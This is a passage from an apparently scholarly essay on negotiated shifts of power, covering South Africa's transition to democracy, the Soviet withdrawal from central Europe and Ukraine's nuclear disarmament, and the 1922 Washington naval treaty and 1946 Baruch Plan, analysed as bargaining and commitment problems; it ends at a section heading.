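The theory fits South Africa only in part. By the late 1980s unrest was close to continuous, which according to the theory should have made promised transfers more believable. The government did raise transfers, and Fourie's *Will Madiba's Long Walk to Freedom Ever End?* reports that black and white state pensions were equal by 1993. But the ANC wanted control of the state, and pensions could not substitute for that.

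University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* raises another objection, that many states could not collect redistributive taxes before they widened the vote. This matters less for South Africa, which already had a modern tax system. The model has a more serious gap. It explains how an elite can make a believable promise to the majority, but whites also needed one from the majority. Inman and Rubinfeld argue that dictatorships resist democracy mainly because a new majority cannot easily promise not to exploit the old elite. Much of the bargaining after 1990 was about solving this problem.

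### From the unbanning to the election

On 2 February 1990 de Klerk lifted the bans on the ANC, the South African Communist Party and dozens of other organisations. Nelson Mandela left prison nine days later. In August the ANC suspended its armed struggle, and in December 1991 some twenty parties opened the Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA).

White voters could veto a settlement, since de Klerk had promised to consult them. He held the referendum early, on 17 March 1992, and almost 69% voted to continue the negotiations. Because they approved the process before anyone knew its outcome, he never had to ask them to approve the final terms.

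CODESA stalled in May over majority rule and the powers of the regions. The National Party had proposed a loose confederation governed by a coalition with a rotating chair. Decisions would have needed consensus or special majorities, which would have given whites a lasting veto. The ANC turned to strikes and marches. On 17 June attackers from a hostel for migrant workers killed about 45 people in the township of Boipatong, and six days later the ANC broke off the talks, as The Independent reported.

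Some in the ANC wanted to bring the regime down through mass protest, as East Germans had done in 1989. Politicsweb's *The SACP since 1990* associates this approach with Ronnie Kasrils, a communist who played a major part in the events leading up to the Bisho massacre of 7 September, when soldiers of the Ciskei homeland fired on ANC marchers. More cautious leaders, including the communist Joe Slovo, favoured a compromise.

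Nineteen days after Bisho, de Klerk and Mandela signed the Record of Understanding (PA-X, *Record of Understanding*, 1992). According to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Yields on Prisoners; Summit Is Today*, the ANC had cut its conditions for a summit from fourteen to three: freeing political prisoners, fencing off violent hostels and banning dangerous weapons in public. De Klerk agreed to all three and released three ANC fighters who had killed nine white people between them. This distressed National Party supporters in Natal, The Independent reported.

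The talks survived another shock in April 1993, when a white extremist murdered Chris Hani, the popular leader of the Communist Party. Mandela appealed for calm on television, and within three months the negotiators had set an election date. They agreed on an interim constitution in November. A council of the negotiating parties began supervising the government in December, and South Africans of all races voted on 27 April 1994. The ANC won 62.7% of the vote and Mandela became president.

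### What made the promises believable

The ANC had majority support but no way to defeat the army. Slovo argued in 1992 that since neither side had won the struggle, neither could expect the other to surrender in negotiations. He considered a compromise acceptable if it did not permanently block further progress (interview with The Independent). He proposed "sunset clauses", under which the ANC would share power for a fixed period, keep existing officials in their jobs and grant amnesties. According to We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause*, the ANC also had no civil service of its own ready to take over, and Slovo thought the old officials would do less harm working inside the new government than sabotaging it from outside.

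Many in the ANC were furious. Pallo Jordan, another of its leaders, warned that the movement would be "building its own funeral pyre" if it guaranteed the positions of the civil service, police and army (Green Left's *Winning democracy in South Africa*). The ANC leadership still adopted most of the plan.

Any party with at least twenty of the 400 National Assembly seats could claim a share of cabinet posts until 30 April 1999. De Klerk became one of two deputy presidents. His party had cabinet seats but no veto, a much weaker position than it had demanded at CODESA, and it left the government in mid-1996. By then the constitution was nearly complete, so power-sharing had already served its purpose of getting the old rulers through the most uncertain years.

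The interim constitution protected officials' jobs and pensions, so the people best placed to obstruct the new government had a personal reason not to. Amnesty gave soldiers and police a similar reason, but it came with conditions. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which the new parliament created in 1995, could grant amnesty only to people who fully disclosed what they had done, and only for crimes that were political and proportionate (Kris Yotam's wiki's *Truth and Reconciliation Commission (South Africa)*). Members of the liberation movements had to apply on the same terms.

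The hardest dispute between the ANC and the National Party was over who would write the final constitution. The ANC insisted that only an elected assembly had the right to do so, but the National Party feared what an assembly with an ANC majority would write. They agreed on 34 principles in advance, which the elected parliament would have to follow when it drafted and adopted the text by a two-thirds majority. A new Constitutional Court would decide whether the text complied with the principles. Whites therefore gave up power in two steps and avoided a single jump, the kind of shift that is most dangerous under Powell's condition.

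In May 1996 about 86% of the assembly voted to adopt a constitutional text. On 6 September the Court unanimously refused to certify it. Among other faults, the text made constitutional amendments too easy, failed to entrench the bill of rights, did too little to protect the auditor-general's independence and left the provinces with substantially weaker powers than before. The assembly passed a revised version on 11 October, and the Court certified it on 4 December (Constitutional Court of South Africa, *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution*, 1996). The Court had shown that it could act as an enforcer against an overwhelming majority, but this was an easy case, because the Court had said the faults would not be hard to fix and Mandela's government had little reason to defy it.

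The property clause gave owners less than they wanted. Farmers' and business groups asked the Court to reject it because it allowed expropriation for land reform and did not guarantee owners the market price. The Court found no universal rule that barred expropriation for land reform or required compensation at the market price. The clause gave owners a right to compensation but did not fix the amount.

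Other researchers think economic facts reassured whites more than legal texts did. Inman and Rubinfeld credit mainly the design of the provinces. Middle- and upper-income voters could expect to control the Western Cape, and the provinces ran schools and clinics with money from the national government. If that government taxed the rich too heavily, the province could let services decline for its many poor residents, whom the ANC cared about. However, the ANC led the Western Cape's government from 2004 to 2009, which removed the supposed deterrent, and it still did not seize property or raise taxes to ruinous levels.

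Bedasso (2014), in *Political transition in a small open economy*, points instead to the threat that the elite would move its money abroad. In his model, if nearly all the elite's wealth can leave, democracy causes it to leave. If hardly any can, the majority taxes it freely, so the elite resists democracy. If some of it can, voters accept lower taxes to keep the money at home, provided that inequality isn't too great. Bedasso argues that white South Africans reached this middle position as their wealth spread from mines and farms into finance. South Africa's high inequality is a problem for this argument. He relies on signs that gaps in wages and skills were narrowing, and Fourie's figures partly support him, since differences between black and white incomes accounted for 62% of inequality in 1975 and 33% in 1996.

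### The violence

*Political Violence in the Era of Negotiations and Transition, 1990-1994*, a chapter of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's report, cites a count of some 14,000 political deaths between mid-1990 and the election, or about 300 a month. Another chapter of the report gives about 15,000 for 1990–1994, compared with 3,500 in the preceding five years. The negotiated transfer was therefore much deadlier than the last years of open repression, though far less deadly than the civil war many had feared.

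Most of the killing took place around Johannesburg and in Natal, including the KwaZulu homeland. Between July 1990 and June 1993, monitors counted 4,756 deaths in the Johannesburg region and 3,653 in Natal. In both places, ANC supporters fought supporters of Inkatha, a Zulu nationalist movement led by Mangosuthu Buthelezi, the chief minister of KwaZulu. Inkatha became a national party in July 1990 and tried to build support around Johannesburg, while armed "self-defence units" formed in ANC strongholds.

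Monitors attributed 518 deaths between July 1991 and June 1993 to the security forces, mostly from shooting at crowds. Attackers killed 268 police officers over the same two years. The armed wing of the Pan Africanist Congress, a rival liberation movement, attacked white civilians. White extremists murdered black people at random and set off bombs before the election.

For the whole period it investigated, 1960 to 1994, the commission attributed about 4,500 reported killings to Inkatha, 2,700 to the police and 1,300 to the ANC. Fewer victims from Inkatha's side came forward, so these figures probably understate the ANC's share.

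Many South Africans suspected that a "third force" inside the state was stirring up the violence to wreck the talks. Judge Richard Goldstone at first found no evidence of one. In December 1992 General Pierre Steyn told de Klerk that army units had probably taken part in massacres on commuter trains, though he lacked evidence that would stand up in court. De Klerk asked three senior generals to list the officers who should face action. They left themselves off the list, although Steyn's report had recommended action against them. In March 1994 Goldstone reported that the police had been arming Inkatha. De Klerk could not, or would not, discipline his generals, so he was in a poor position to promise that they would accept defeat. This helps explain why the ANC conceded amnesty and pensions.

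### Inkatha and the white right

The Record of Understanding was partly a deal against Inkatha. Its hostel and weapons measures were aimed at Inkatha supporters, The Independent noted, and by signing it de Klerk gave up his hope of using Inkatha's votes to force the ANC into permanent power-sharing. Inkatha then joined several homeland governments and white right-wing groups in an alliance that left the talks in July 1993. Inkatha's chief negotiator threatened civil war if the election went ahead without it. Political deaths rose from 267 in June to 605 in July and 705 in August.

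The two main parties kept to the election date while continuing to offer the alliance concessions. The alliance broke up in March 1994. The ruler of the Bophuthatswana homeland refused to take part in the election, and his civil servants and police rebelled. Armed white extremists drove in to support him, and as their convoy was leaving, a local policeman shot three of them dead in front of cameras. Constand Viljoen, a former head of the armed forces with a large following among white farmers and reservists, had provisionally registered a party for the election a few days before. After the collapse in Bophuthatswana, he submitted a list of candidates and committed to taking part. To draw in his followers, the negotiators added a principle allowing the constitution to recognise self-determination for a cultural community. This gave Afrikaners, the descendants of mainly Dutch settlers, a legal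 way to argue for a homeland of their own, which they never obtained.

Inkatha agreed to take part only on 19 April, eight days before the vote, after the government and the ANC agreed to recognise the Zulu monarchy. Officials had to add its name to the printed ballot papers with stickers. It won the province of KwaZulu-Natal, and Buthelezi became home affairs minister. The ANC gave up little in its concessions to these spoilers. The concessions worked because the alliance was already breaking up and the election would clearly go ahead without it, so parties that stayed out would lose the chance of office as well as the argument. Inkatha later boycotted the drafting of the final constitution, and political killings continued in KwaZulu-Natal at a lower level.

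### Political power moved, wealth mostly did not

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, extending the vote leads to redistribution. This happened in Britain, where income inequality fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, after two extensions of the vote, on a scale from 0 (equal incomes) to 1 (one person has everything). South Africa's new governments taxed the better-off and spent far more on grants, housing and schools for the poor, but ownership changed much less.

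The economists Aroop Chatterjee, Léo Czajka and Amory Gethin estimate that the richest tenth of South Africans owned about 86% of the country's wealth in 2017, and found no sign that wealth had become more equal since 1993. An official land audit in 2017 found that white people owned 72% of the farmland held by individuals, rather than by companies, trusts or the state. Black Africans, about four-fifths of the population, owned 4%. The agricultural economists Wandile Sihlobo and Johann Kirsten estimate that about a quarter of formerly white-owned farmland has been redistributed or restored, including through state purchases, private sales and land claims settled in cash. In 1994 the ANC had aimed for 30% within five years.

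Critics on the left expected this. During CODESA, a Trotskyist group was already calling the ANC's leaders "willing partners in a sell-out", in a document preserved in the Marxists' Internet Archive's *Leninist-Trotskyist Tendency Index*. A more moderate criticism is that the negotiators protected existing property when white people owned nearly all of it, and so made apartheid's distribution of wealth the starting point for democracy. Carnegie Endowment (2021) describes a bargain in which the white economic elite got the rule of law and protection for property, while the new leaders got a commitment to economic transformation, including a programme to bring black South Africans into business ownership. It argues that most South Africans had good reason to feel that the system was still unfair to them, and that this made the settlement more fragile.

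Defenders of the bargain compare it with what would have happened without it. Inman and Rubinfeld estimate that a typical poor South African gained about $20,000 in lifetime earnings from the transition, and a typical member of the elite about $45,000. But the estimate assumes that apartheid would have continued with a shrinking economy, and almost any settlement would look good against that baseline.

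Both sides tend to overstate how much of the inequality the constitution explains. It never required the state to pay the full market price for land. For years ANC governments chose to buy only from willing sellers and spent well under 1% of the national budget on land reform. In 2017 a parliamentary panel led by Kgalema Motlanthe, a former president, concluded that corruption, weak administration and a lack of political will had held up land reform more than the duty to compensate owners. The negotiators' safeguards probably slowed redistribution, but later governments redistributed much less than the constitution allowed.

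The safeguards still limit what the government can do. In December 2021 the ANC tried to amend the property clause to allow expropriation without compensation, but won only 204 of the 267 votes it needed. In January 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa signed an ordinary law that permits such expropriation in limited cases, such as abandoned land. By then the ANC had lost its majority in the 2024 election and was sharing power again, this time because it needed other parties' support to govern.

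## The Soviet withdrawal from central Europe, 1989–1994

The Soviet Union had dominated central Europe since the end of the Second World War, and it gave up that position in a series of hurried bargains. Poland's Communists negotiated an election and lost power as a result. In February 1990, James Baker, the American secretary of state, discussed German reunification in the Kremlin. The Soviet government later let East Germany merge with West Germany inside NATO, the American-led military alliance, and agreed to bring its troops home. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons left on its soil. Hardly anyone died during these negotiations, but Russia later broke its promises to Ukraine by invading it.

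### Poland's Round Table

By 1988 the Polish government could neither repair the economy nor win public support for its attempts. Its leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, had suppressed Solidarity, a trade union with millions of members, by declaring martial law in 1981. In 1987 he lost a referendum on economic reform, having promised to require a majority of all eligible voters rather than of those who voted. Strikes followed in 1988. For *The Collapse of Communist Power in Poland*, Hayden (2006) interviewed leading figures on both sides and found that fear of economic collapse had driven the party to negotiate. It wanted Solidarity to share responsibility for painful reforms. Solidarity's leaders, headed by Lech Wałęsa, also had reason to hurry because younger and more radical strikers were challenging them.

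The talks ran from 6 February to 5 April 1989. The party agreed to legalise Solidarity, and Solidarity agreed in return to take part in an election designed to keep the Communists in power. The deal reserved 299 of the 460 seats (65%) in the Sejm, the lower house, for the Communists and their allies, and opened the other 161 to competition. Voters would freely elect a new Senate of 100 members. The two houses together would choose a president, a post meant for Jaruzelski. The next Sejm election, in 1993, would be fully competitive.

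Much of the final bargaining was over the majority the Sejm would need to override a Senate veto. The Communists wanted three-fifths, exactly the share of seats reserved for them and their two main allies. Solidarity held out for two-thirds, slightly more than the whole governing coalition was sure to have, and got it. Aleksander Kwaśniewski, a young minister, had offered a freely elected Senate without consulting his fellow negotiators, to make the presidency easier for Solidarity to accept.

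On 4 June Solidarity won about 70% of the vote and the party about 25%. After a second round, Solidarity had all 161 open seats in the Sejm and 99 of the 100 in the Senate. The government side had put 35 prominent figures on an unopposed national list, where each needed only half the votes, but voters crossed out so many names that only two were elected.

The reserved seats should still have kept the Communists in office, but the party held only 173 of them, and the rest belonged to smaller parties that had always voted with it. After the election, some members of these parties spoke of refusing to support a Communist president or prime minister, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Solidarity Comes to Power*. Opposition leaders worried that shutting the Communists out might provoke hardliners or neighbouring Communist states. In July, several Solidarity members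 spoiled their ballots so that Jaruzelski could become president, and he won with one vote more than he needed. The Peasant and Democratic parties then changed sides, and their 103 seats gave Solidarity a majority. Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Solidarity adviser, formed a government in September and left the army and the police under Communist ministers.

### A deal helped by a mistake

The party would probably have refused this election if it had known the result. In January 1989 about 26% of Poles told pollsters that the party served society well, or probably did. But about 30% of people refused to answer such polls, many of them Solidarity supporters, and others feared their answers were not secret. By May only 14% said they would vote for the government side, against 40% for Solidarity. "We were used to winning the election no matter what," Jaruzelski told Hayden. The prime minister, Mieczysław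 Rakowski, assumed that undecided voters would choose the party, and later could not explain why.

Advisers had warned the party's leaders about majority voting. In March, Andrzej Werblan, a former member of the Politburo, the party's top committee, told Rakowski that the party would not win a single Senate seat under that system. He recommended a proportional system, which would have given it about 30. The few people making the decision found his forecast too gloomy to believe. Werblan recalled that one Politburo member worried instead that the party would do too well and marginalise Solidarity.

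*How Communism Could Have Been Saved* (Kaminski 1999) argues that both sides would have accepted the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates and seats roughly follow votes, and that the Communists would have done far better under it. A rough calculation supports the second claim. If Solidarity had won 70% of the open Sejm seats instead of all of them, it would have had about 113. Allying with the Peasant and Democratic parties would have brought it to 216, short of the 231 needed for a majority.

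Overconfidence usually makes bargains harder, but the Polish Communists overestimated what the settlement would bring them, so they accepted terms they might otherwise have rejected. Some did see the risk. A Solidarity negotiator remembered Stanisław Ciosek, a Politburo member who helped design the division of seats, predicting defeat, and Ciosek maintained that knowing the result in advance would have changed little in the agreement. Kaminski's argument also implies that a better-informed party could have signed a different deal. But Jaruzelski had to get any deal past his own party. In January its Central Committee had accepted the legalisation of Solidarity only after he, Rakowski and two other generals threatened to resign. That threat might not have worked if the committee's members had known they were about to lose power.

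### Two Plus Four

Communist rule collapsed across the region in the autumn of 1989, and East Germany opened the Berlin Wall on 9 November. The two German states could arrange a common currency and government between themselves, but the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France still held legal rights over Germany dating from 1945. The Soviet Union also had about 370,000 troops in eastern Germany, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies OK German Unity*.

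Baker wanted to limit the talks to the two Germanys and the four powers. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1990) records him telling the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in the Kremlin on 9 February that a conference of all 35 European-security states would be too unwieldy, but that they could approve the result afterwards. He also advised waiting until East Germans had voted in March, so that Germans would not feel outsiders were deciding for them. The six governments announced the talks on 13 February, and their foreign ministers met four times from May onwards. They signed the *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1991) in Moscow on 12 September, seven months after the announcement.

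| Party | What it gave |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Its rights over Germany and Berlin; the withdrawal of its troops by the end of 1994; acceptance of Germany's right to choose its alliances |
| Germany | A limit of 370,000 on its armed forces within three to four years; a renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons; acceptance of the Polish border; payments and credits |
| United States, Britain and France | Their rights over Germany and Berlin; a lasting ban on foreign troops and nuclear weapons in eastern Germany |

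West Germany provided the money through separate agreements. It guaranteed a bank credit of 5 billion marks in the summer. In September Gorbachev rejected an offer of 8 billion marks towards moving and rehousing his troops. Two days before the signing, he and Chancellor Helmut Kohl agreed by telephone on 12 billion marks plus an interest-free loan of 3 billion.

The limit on German forces was a negotiated reduction in military power, like the naval limits of 1922. The cut was large, since West Germany alone had almost half a million soldiers. The treaty also linked the Soviet withdrawal to this cut. While Soviet troops remained, the only German units allowed in the east were those outside NATO's command. Neither side therefore had to complete its part of the deal first and trust the other to follow. The last Russian troops left on 31 August 1994, four months early, although the Soviet Union,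 which had signed the treaty, no longer existed.

### "Not one inch"

At the February meeting, Baker argued that a neutral Germany might build its own nuclear weapons. If American forces stayed in a Germany that belonged to NATO, he said, the alliance's military jurisdiction would not move "one inch to the east". He asked whether Gorbachev would prefer this arrangement to an independent Germany without American troops. Gorbachev found much of this realistic but would not commit himself. In the Soviet version, the National Security Archive's *Record of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and James Baker* (1990), Gorbachev calls any broadening of the NATO zone unacceptable, and Baker agrees. This exchange is missing from the partly censored American text.

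NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999 and seven more formerly Communist countries in 2004, including three former Soviet republics. Russian leaders call this expansion a broken promise.

Some of the evidence for their view is strong. The National Security Archive's *NATO Expansion* (2017), a collection of documents from a research group in Washington, places Baker's remark within a "cascade of assurances" from Western leaders. The most explicit statements appear in a paper that rejects the Russian claim, *NATO's Eastward Enlargement* (2018), which the political scientist Hannes Adomeit wrote for BAKS, Germany's security-policy academy. On 6 February the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, told his British counterpart that Moscow needed some assurance that Poland would not join NATO if it left the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Four days later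 he told the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that NATO's non-expansion applied in general and not just to East Germany. *Deal or No Deal?* (Shifrinson, 2016) concludes that American officials also gave informal assurances, never written into an agreement, while seeking a Europe dominated by the United States.

Adomeit regards Genscher's remarks as exploratory, made before the real negotiations. He argues that Baker used "jurisdiction" to mean NATO's command structure in eastern Germany, since neither side expected the Warsaw Pact to dissolve soon. Poland's new prime minister was considering keeping Soviet troops in his country because he was uneasy about a united Germany. Gorbachev said in 2014 that nobody had raised NATO expansion in those years, though in 2009 he had accused the Americans of breaking their word. Kramer (2009) traces much of the controversy to a few conversations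 in early February 1990, and reports that American officials involved in the negotiations deny giving any pledge against NATO expansion.

The treaty contains nothing about NATO membership for Poland or any other country east of Germany. It also departs from Baker's offer by allowing Germany to station its own NATO units in eastern Germany once the Soviet troops had gone, so NATO's jurisdiction moved eastward with Soviet consent. The February formula is therefore hard to treat as a term of the final deal. According to a Soviet-side account published by the National Security Archive, the treaty restricted only nuclear weapons and foreign troops in the former East Germany, but Baker had been talking about something greater.

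The documents best fit a middle position. In *The United States and the NATO Non-extension Assurances of 1990*, Trachtenberg (2021) argues that American leaders were generally explicit that NATO would not extend into Warsaw Pact countries, so the Russians did not invent their complaint. He also argues that the Americans did not set out to mislead them. Gorbachev could have demanded a written promise before signing but did not. Such a promise would also have been objectionable, because six governments would have been limiting the future alliances of countries that had no vote in the talks.

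### Ukraine's nuclear weapons

The end of the Soviet Union left about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads in Ukraine, as well as shorter-range weapons, which Ukraine sent to Russia by May 1992. That month, in the Lisbon Protocol, Ukraine promised to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons. Its parliament then held out for money and security guarantees. In January 1994 the Ukrainian, Russian and American presidents agreed that Ukraine would send the remaining warheads to Russia in exchange for fuel for its nuclear power stations and American help with the costs of dismantling. Russia, the United States and Britain made the security promises in the Budapest Memorandum, signed on 5 December. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

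Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They agreed to consult if questions arose about these commitments. They also promised to ask the United Nations Security Council to act if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but Russia had a veto there. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight for Ukraine.

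Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. When Ukraine asked for consultations in March 2014, the Russian foreign minister did not attend. President Vladimir Putin suggested that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state, to which Russia had no obligations. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and later sent large amounts of weapons, though the Budapest Memorandum did not require them to.

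The main weakness of the bargain was its timing. Ukraine had fulfilled its whole side by 1996, while Russia had to keep its promise indefinitely, even as it changed leaders and regained its strength. In Germany, both sides completed the exchange within four years, and Moscow kept troops there until the end.

How much Ukraine gave up depends on whether it could ever have used the weapons. Moscow controlled the launch codes. Soviet designers had built the missiles to reach the United States, which made them poorly suited to nearby targets in Russia. Ukraine also had no plant to make or service warheads, so the ones it held would have become unreliable and eventually unsafe. But it had physical custody of the weapons, a large missile factory with experienced engineers, and bombers that could carry cruise missiles. Some specialists thought it could have gained control of the weapons in a year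 or two. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear force, because nothing else would reliably deter Russia.

Trying to gain control of the nuclear weapons on its territory would have been dangerous for Ukraine. For a year or more, its nuclear programme would have threatened Russia without yet being able to deter it, and sudden shifts of this kind make a preventive attack more likely. Ukraine would probably also have lost Western aid while its economy was collapsing. In 1994 it therefore had more to gain from trading the weapons away than from keeping them. It is much harder to judge whether a working deterrent would have prevented the later war, but the Budapest deal can be criticised without settling that question, because Ukraine could have given up the weapons and still demanded more in return, such as military aid that did not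 depend on Russia keeping its promises.

### Why it went so fast, and what the haste cost

Soviet leaders badly needed money. Baker told Gorbachev in February 1990 that freeing prices without preparation could bring inflation of 1,000% or more, and West Germany was rich enough to help at once. But its final offer was worth only about $10 billion, which was little in return for giving up a position the Soviet Union had held for 45 years. The payments are therefore a better explanation for Gorbachev's decision to sign in September than for his willingness to leave at all.

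Gorbachev's refusal to use force mattered more. Soviet troops had crushed revolts in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Once local Communists could no longer count on those troops, they had to bargain. Under Powell's condition, Moscow had no reason to fight the West over its decline, because a nuclear war would have destroyed far more than half of what was at stake. Repression in Warsaw or East Berlin would have been much less destructive, and Gorbachev ruled it out by choice. His government was less restrained inside the Soviet Union. In January 1991 its troops killed fourteen people in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, which had declared independence.

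Few people had to agree. Ten or twelve people settled the Polish party's position on the Senate, and the reformers kept even some Politburo members out of their discussions. Gorbachev likewise decided on Germany with a handful of advisers. Dodis' *Memo for the Foreign Minister of the Soviet Union, Eduard Shevardnaze* (2019) shows that officials of the six governments agreed on 19 July to exchange drafts of the treaty by 15 August and planned to finish the text in Berlin in early September. When a late question arose about what "deployed" meant in the ban on foreign troops, they left it for the German government to decide.

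Opponents who had been left out of the decision could still try to seize power. On 18 August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the head of the KGB and other senior officials had Gorbachev confined to his holiday home, and the next day they declared a state of emergency. Their coup had failed by 21 August, after three deaths in Moscow. Gorbachev had been due to sign a treaty on 20 August transferring power to the Soviet republics, so the loss of central Europe was at most one of the plotters' grievances. But the attempt showed how little time the negotiators had had. Jaruzelski told Hayden that a coup in 1989 could have been much worse. By August 1991 the German treaty had been in force for five months. Slower talks might have won over more of the Soviet elite, or hardliners might have taken power before there was an agreed date for the troops to leave.

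The resentment lasted much longer. At the Budapest summit where he signed the promises to Ukraine, President Boris Yeltsin accused the United States of trying to split the continent again through NATO expansion. According to the National Security Archive, President Bill Clinton had repeatedly assured him that any enlargement would be slow and bring no surprises. The Archive also says Putin's 2007 Munich speech echoed Yeltsin's anger. War on the Rocks' *Promises Made, Promises Broken?* attributes the mixed messages of the early 1990s to American officials' uncertainty about what to do, rather than to a plan to exploit Russia's weakness.

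This grievance is a poor explanation for the attack on Ukraine. NATO had declined to offer Ukraine a path to membership in 2008, and the country was officially non-aligned when Russia took Crimea. But because the 1990 treaty had no clause on NATO's future, Russian governments could justify their actions by citing a promise whose existence nobody could prove or disprove. Any such clause would have made that harder, but the six governments would have had to discuss a question on which they might not have agreed by September.

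## The Washington naval treaty of 1922 and the Baruch Plan of 1946

The limit on German troops was a small part of a larger settlement, but on two earlier occasions governments bargained mainly over weapons. In Chadefaux's model, two sides can avoid war by bargaining this way, however fast power is shifting. In 1921–22 the largest naval powers agreed in about twelve weeks to limits that lasted almost fifteen years. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international ownership, but the talks had effectively failed by the end of the year.

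### Twelve weeks in Washington

After the First World War Britain still had the largest navy, but its big ships were ageing, and the United States and Japan were quickly building newer ones. Support for the American programme was weak. According to the U.S. Navy, President Woodrow Wilson's 1919 plan for more than fifty new front-line ships would have moved the American navy ahead of Britain's, but voters rejected his agenda in 1920. His successor, Warren Harding, saw that arms limitation would be popular.

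The secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing a ten-year halt to building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and naming the ones each navy should scrap. Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) puts the total at sixty-six ships, including four that Britain had authorised but not begun. The largest share of the tonnage was American, so Hughes was making a concession before he asked for one. The concession was probably smaller than it seemed, since Congress might never have paid to finish the ships.

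The treaty of 6 February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. This set a ratio of 5:5:3 among the three largest navies. Britain had been the dominant naval power for more than a century, and it peacefully accepted equality with the United States. The United States, the rising power, gave up the larger fleet it could have afforded.

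Japan had asked for seven tons to every ten American tons. The Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* describes how a secret codebreaking office in New York, with a staff of about fourteen, read the Japanese delegation's instructions. On 28 November Tokyo sent a telegram authorising the delegates to accept 5:5:3, or six tons to every ten American tons, if pressed. Yardley's office had decoded it by 2 December, Hughes kept pressing, and Japan gave way about a week later. The difference between the two ratios was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

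Because Hughes knew Japan's limit, he could push to it without risking a breakdown. It is less clear whether the conference would have failed without the codebreakers. Tokyo's instructions show that it wanted to avoid a clash with the United States, so a less well-informed Hughes might have settled for a slightly worse ratio.

In return, Japan also got an agreement that the three powers would not strengthen their bases on most of their Pacific islands, so the American and British fleets would have had to fight far from a secure harbour. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that this left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Japan also kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had wanted to scrap, and the United States and Britain kept or built extra ships to match.

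### Why battleships were easy to limit

A battleship took about three years to build, in one of a few large dockyards, and nobody could hide it once it was afloat, so the Washington treaty had no provision for inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it began a new capital ship and how large the ship would be. Every navy had six months to make its condemned ships unfit for war and eighteen months to finish scrapping them. If one navy had stopped scrapping, the others would have noticed and could have stopped too. The promises were believable without an enforcer because a government that broke them would have given its rivals years to respond.

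Countries could lie more easily about the size of their ships than about the number. Some Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons by a tenth or more. The treaty also didn't limit the number of cruisers and submarines, so countries competed to build those instead. A conference in London extended the limits to these ships in 1930. Japan again wanted a higher ratio, and Aberystwyth University reports that agreeing on a formula took nearly two months.

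The compromise angered Japan's navy, and nationalist officers gained influence after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. American intelligence badly underestimated the ship's size because Japan concealed it, which showed that counting battleships had been easy partly because governments had allowed it.

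Munson notes in *ONI and the Washington Naval Conference of 1921-1922* that the conference has a poor reputation because it did not prevent the naval race before the Second World War. That is a demanding standard, since a treaty on ships could not control what Japan's later rulers wanted. The treaty did end a race between Britain and the United States that neither could easily afford, and its notice period gave them two years' warning of Japan's withdrawal.

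### A plan to own the atom

In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders disagreed about how long that would last. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought Soviet industry was far too backward to come close. The United States was the declining side in its rivalry with the Soviet Union, although many of its officials did not think so.

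In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second most senior official. The committee asked a board of consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity agency, chaired the board, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) set out the board's plan and became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

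The consultants did not think inspection alone would work, because most of the steps in producing atomic power are also steps towards a bomb. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and dangerous plants. Governments could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed was useless for weapons. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would have a great advantage if the system collapsed. The consultants estimated that a country that seized a plant would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, and the others could go to war with it before then.

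President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch left mining and refining to private companies under the Authority's supervision. He also added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, recounts that Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed this addition. They thought no plan could offer more than a warning.

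The United States had itself insisted on a veto when it helped write the UN Charter, because Congress would not let other countries order American troops into battle. Giving up the veto on atomic matters would probably have achieved little, because the only real punishment for a great power was war, and countries willing to fight one did not need the Security Council's permission. But Baruch had told the public that giving it up was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

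### Who disarms first

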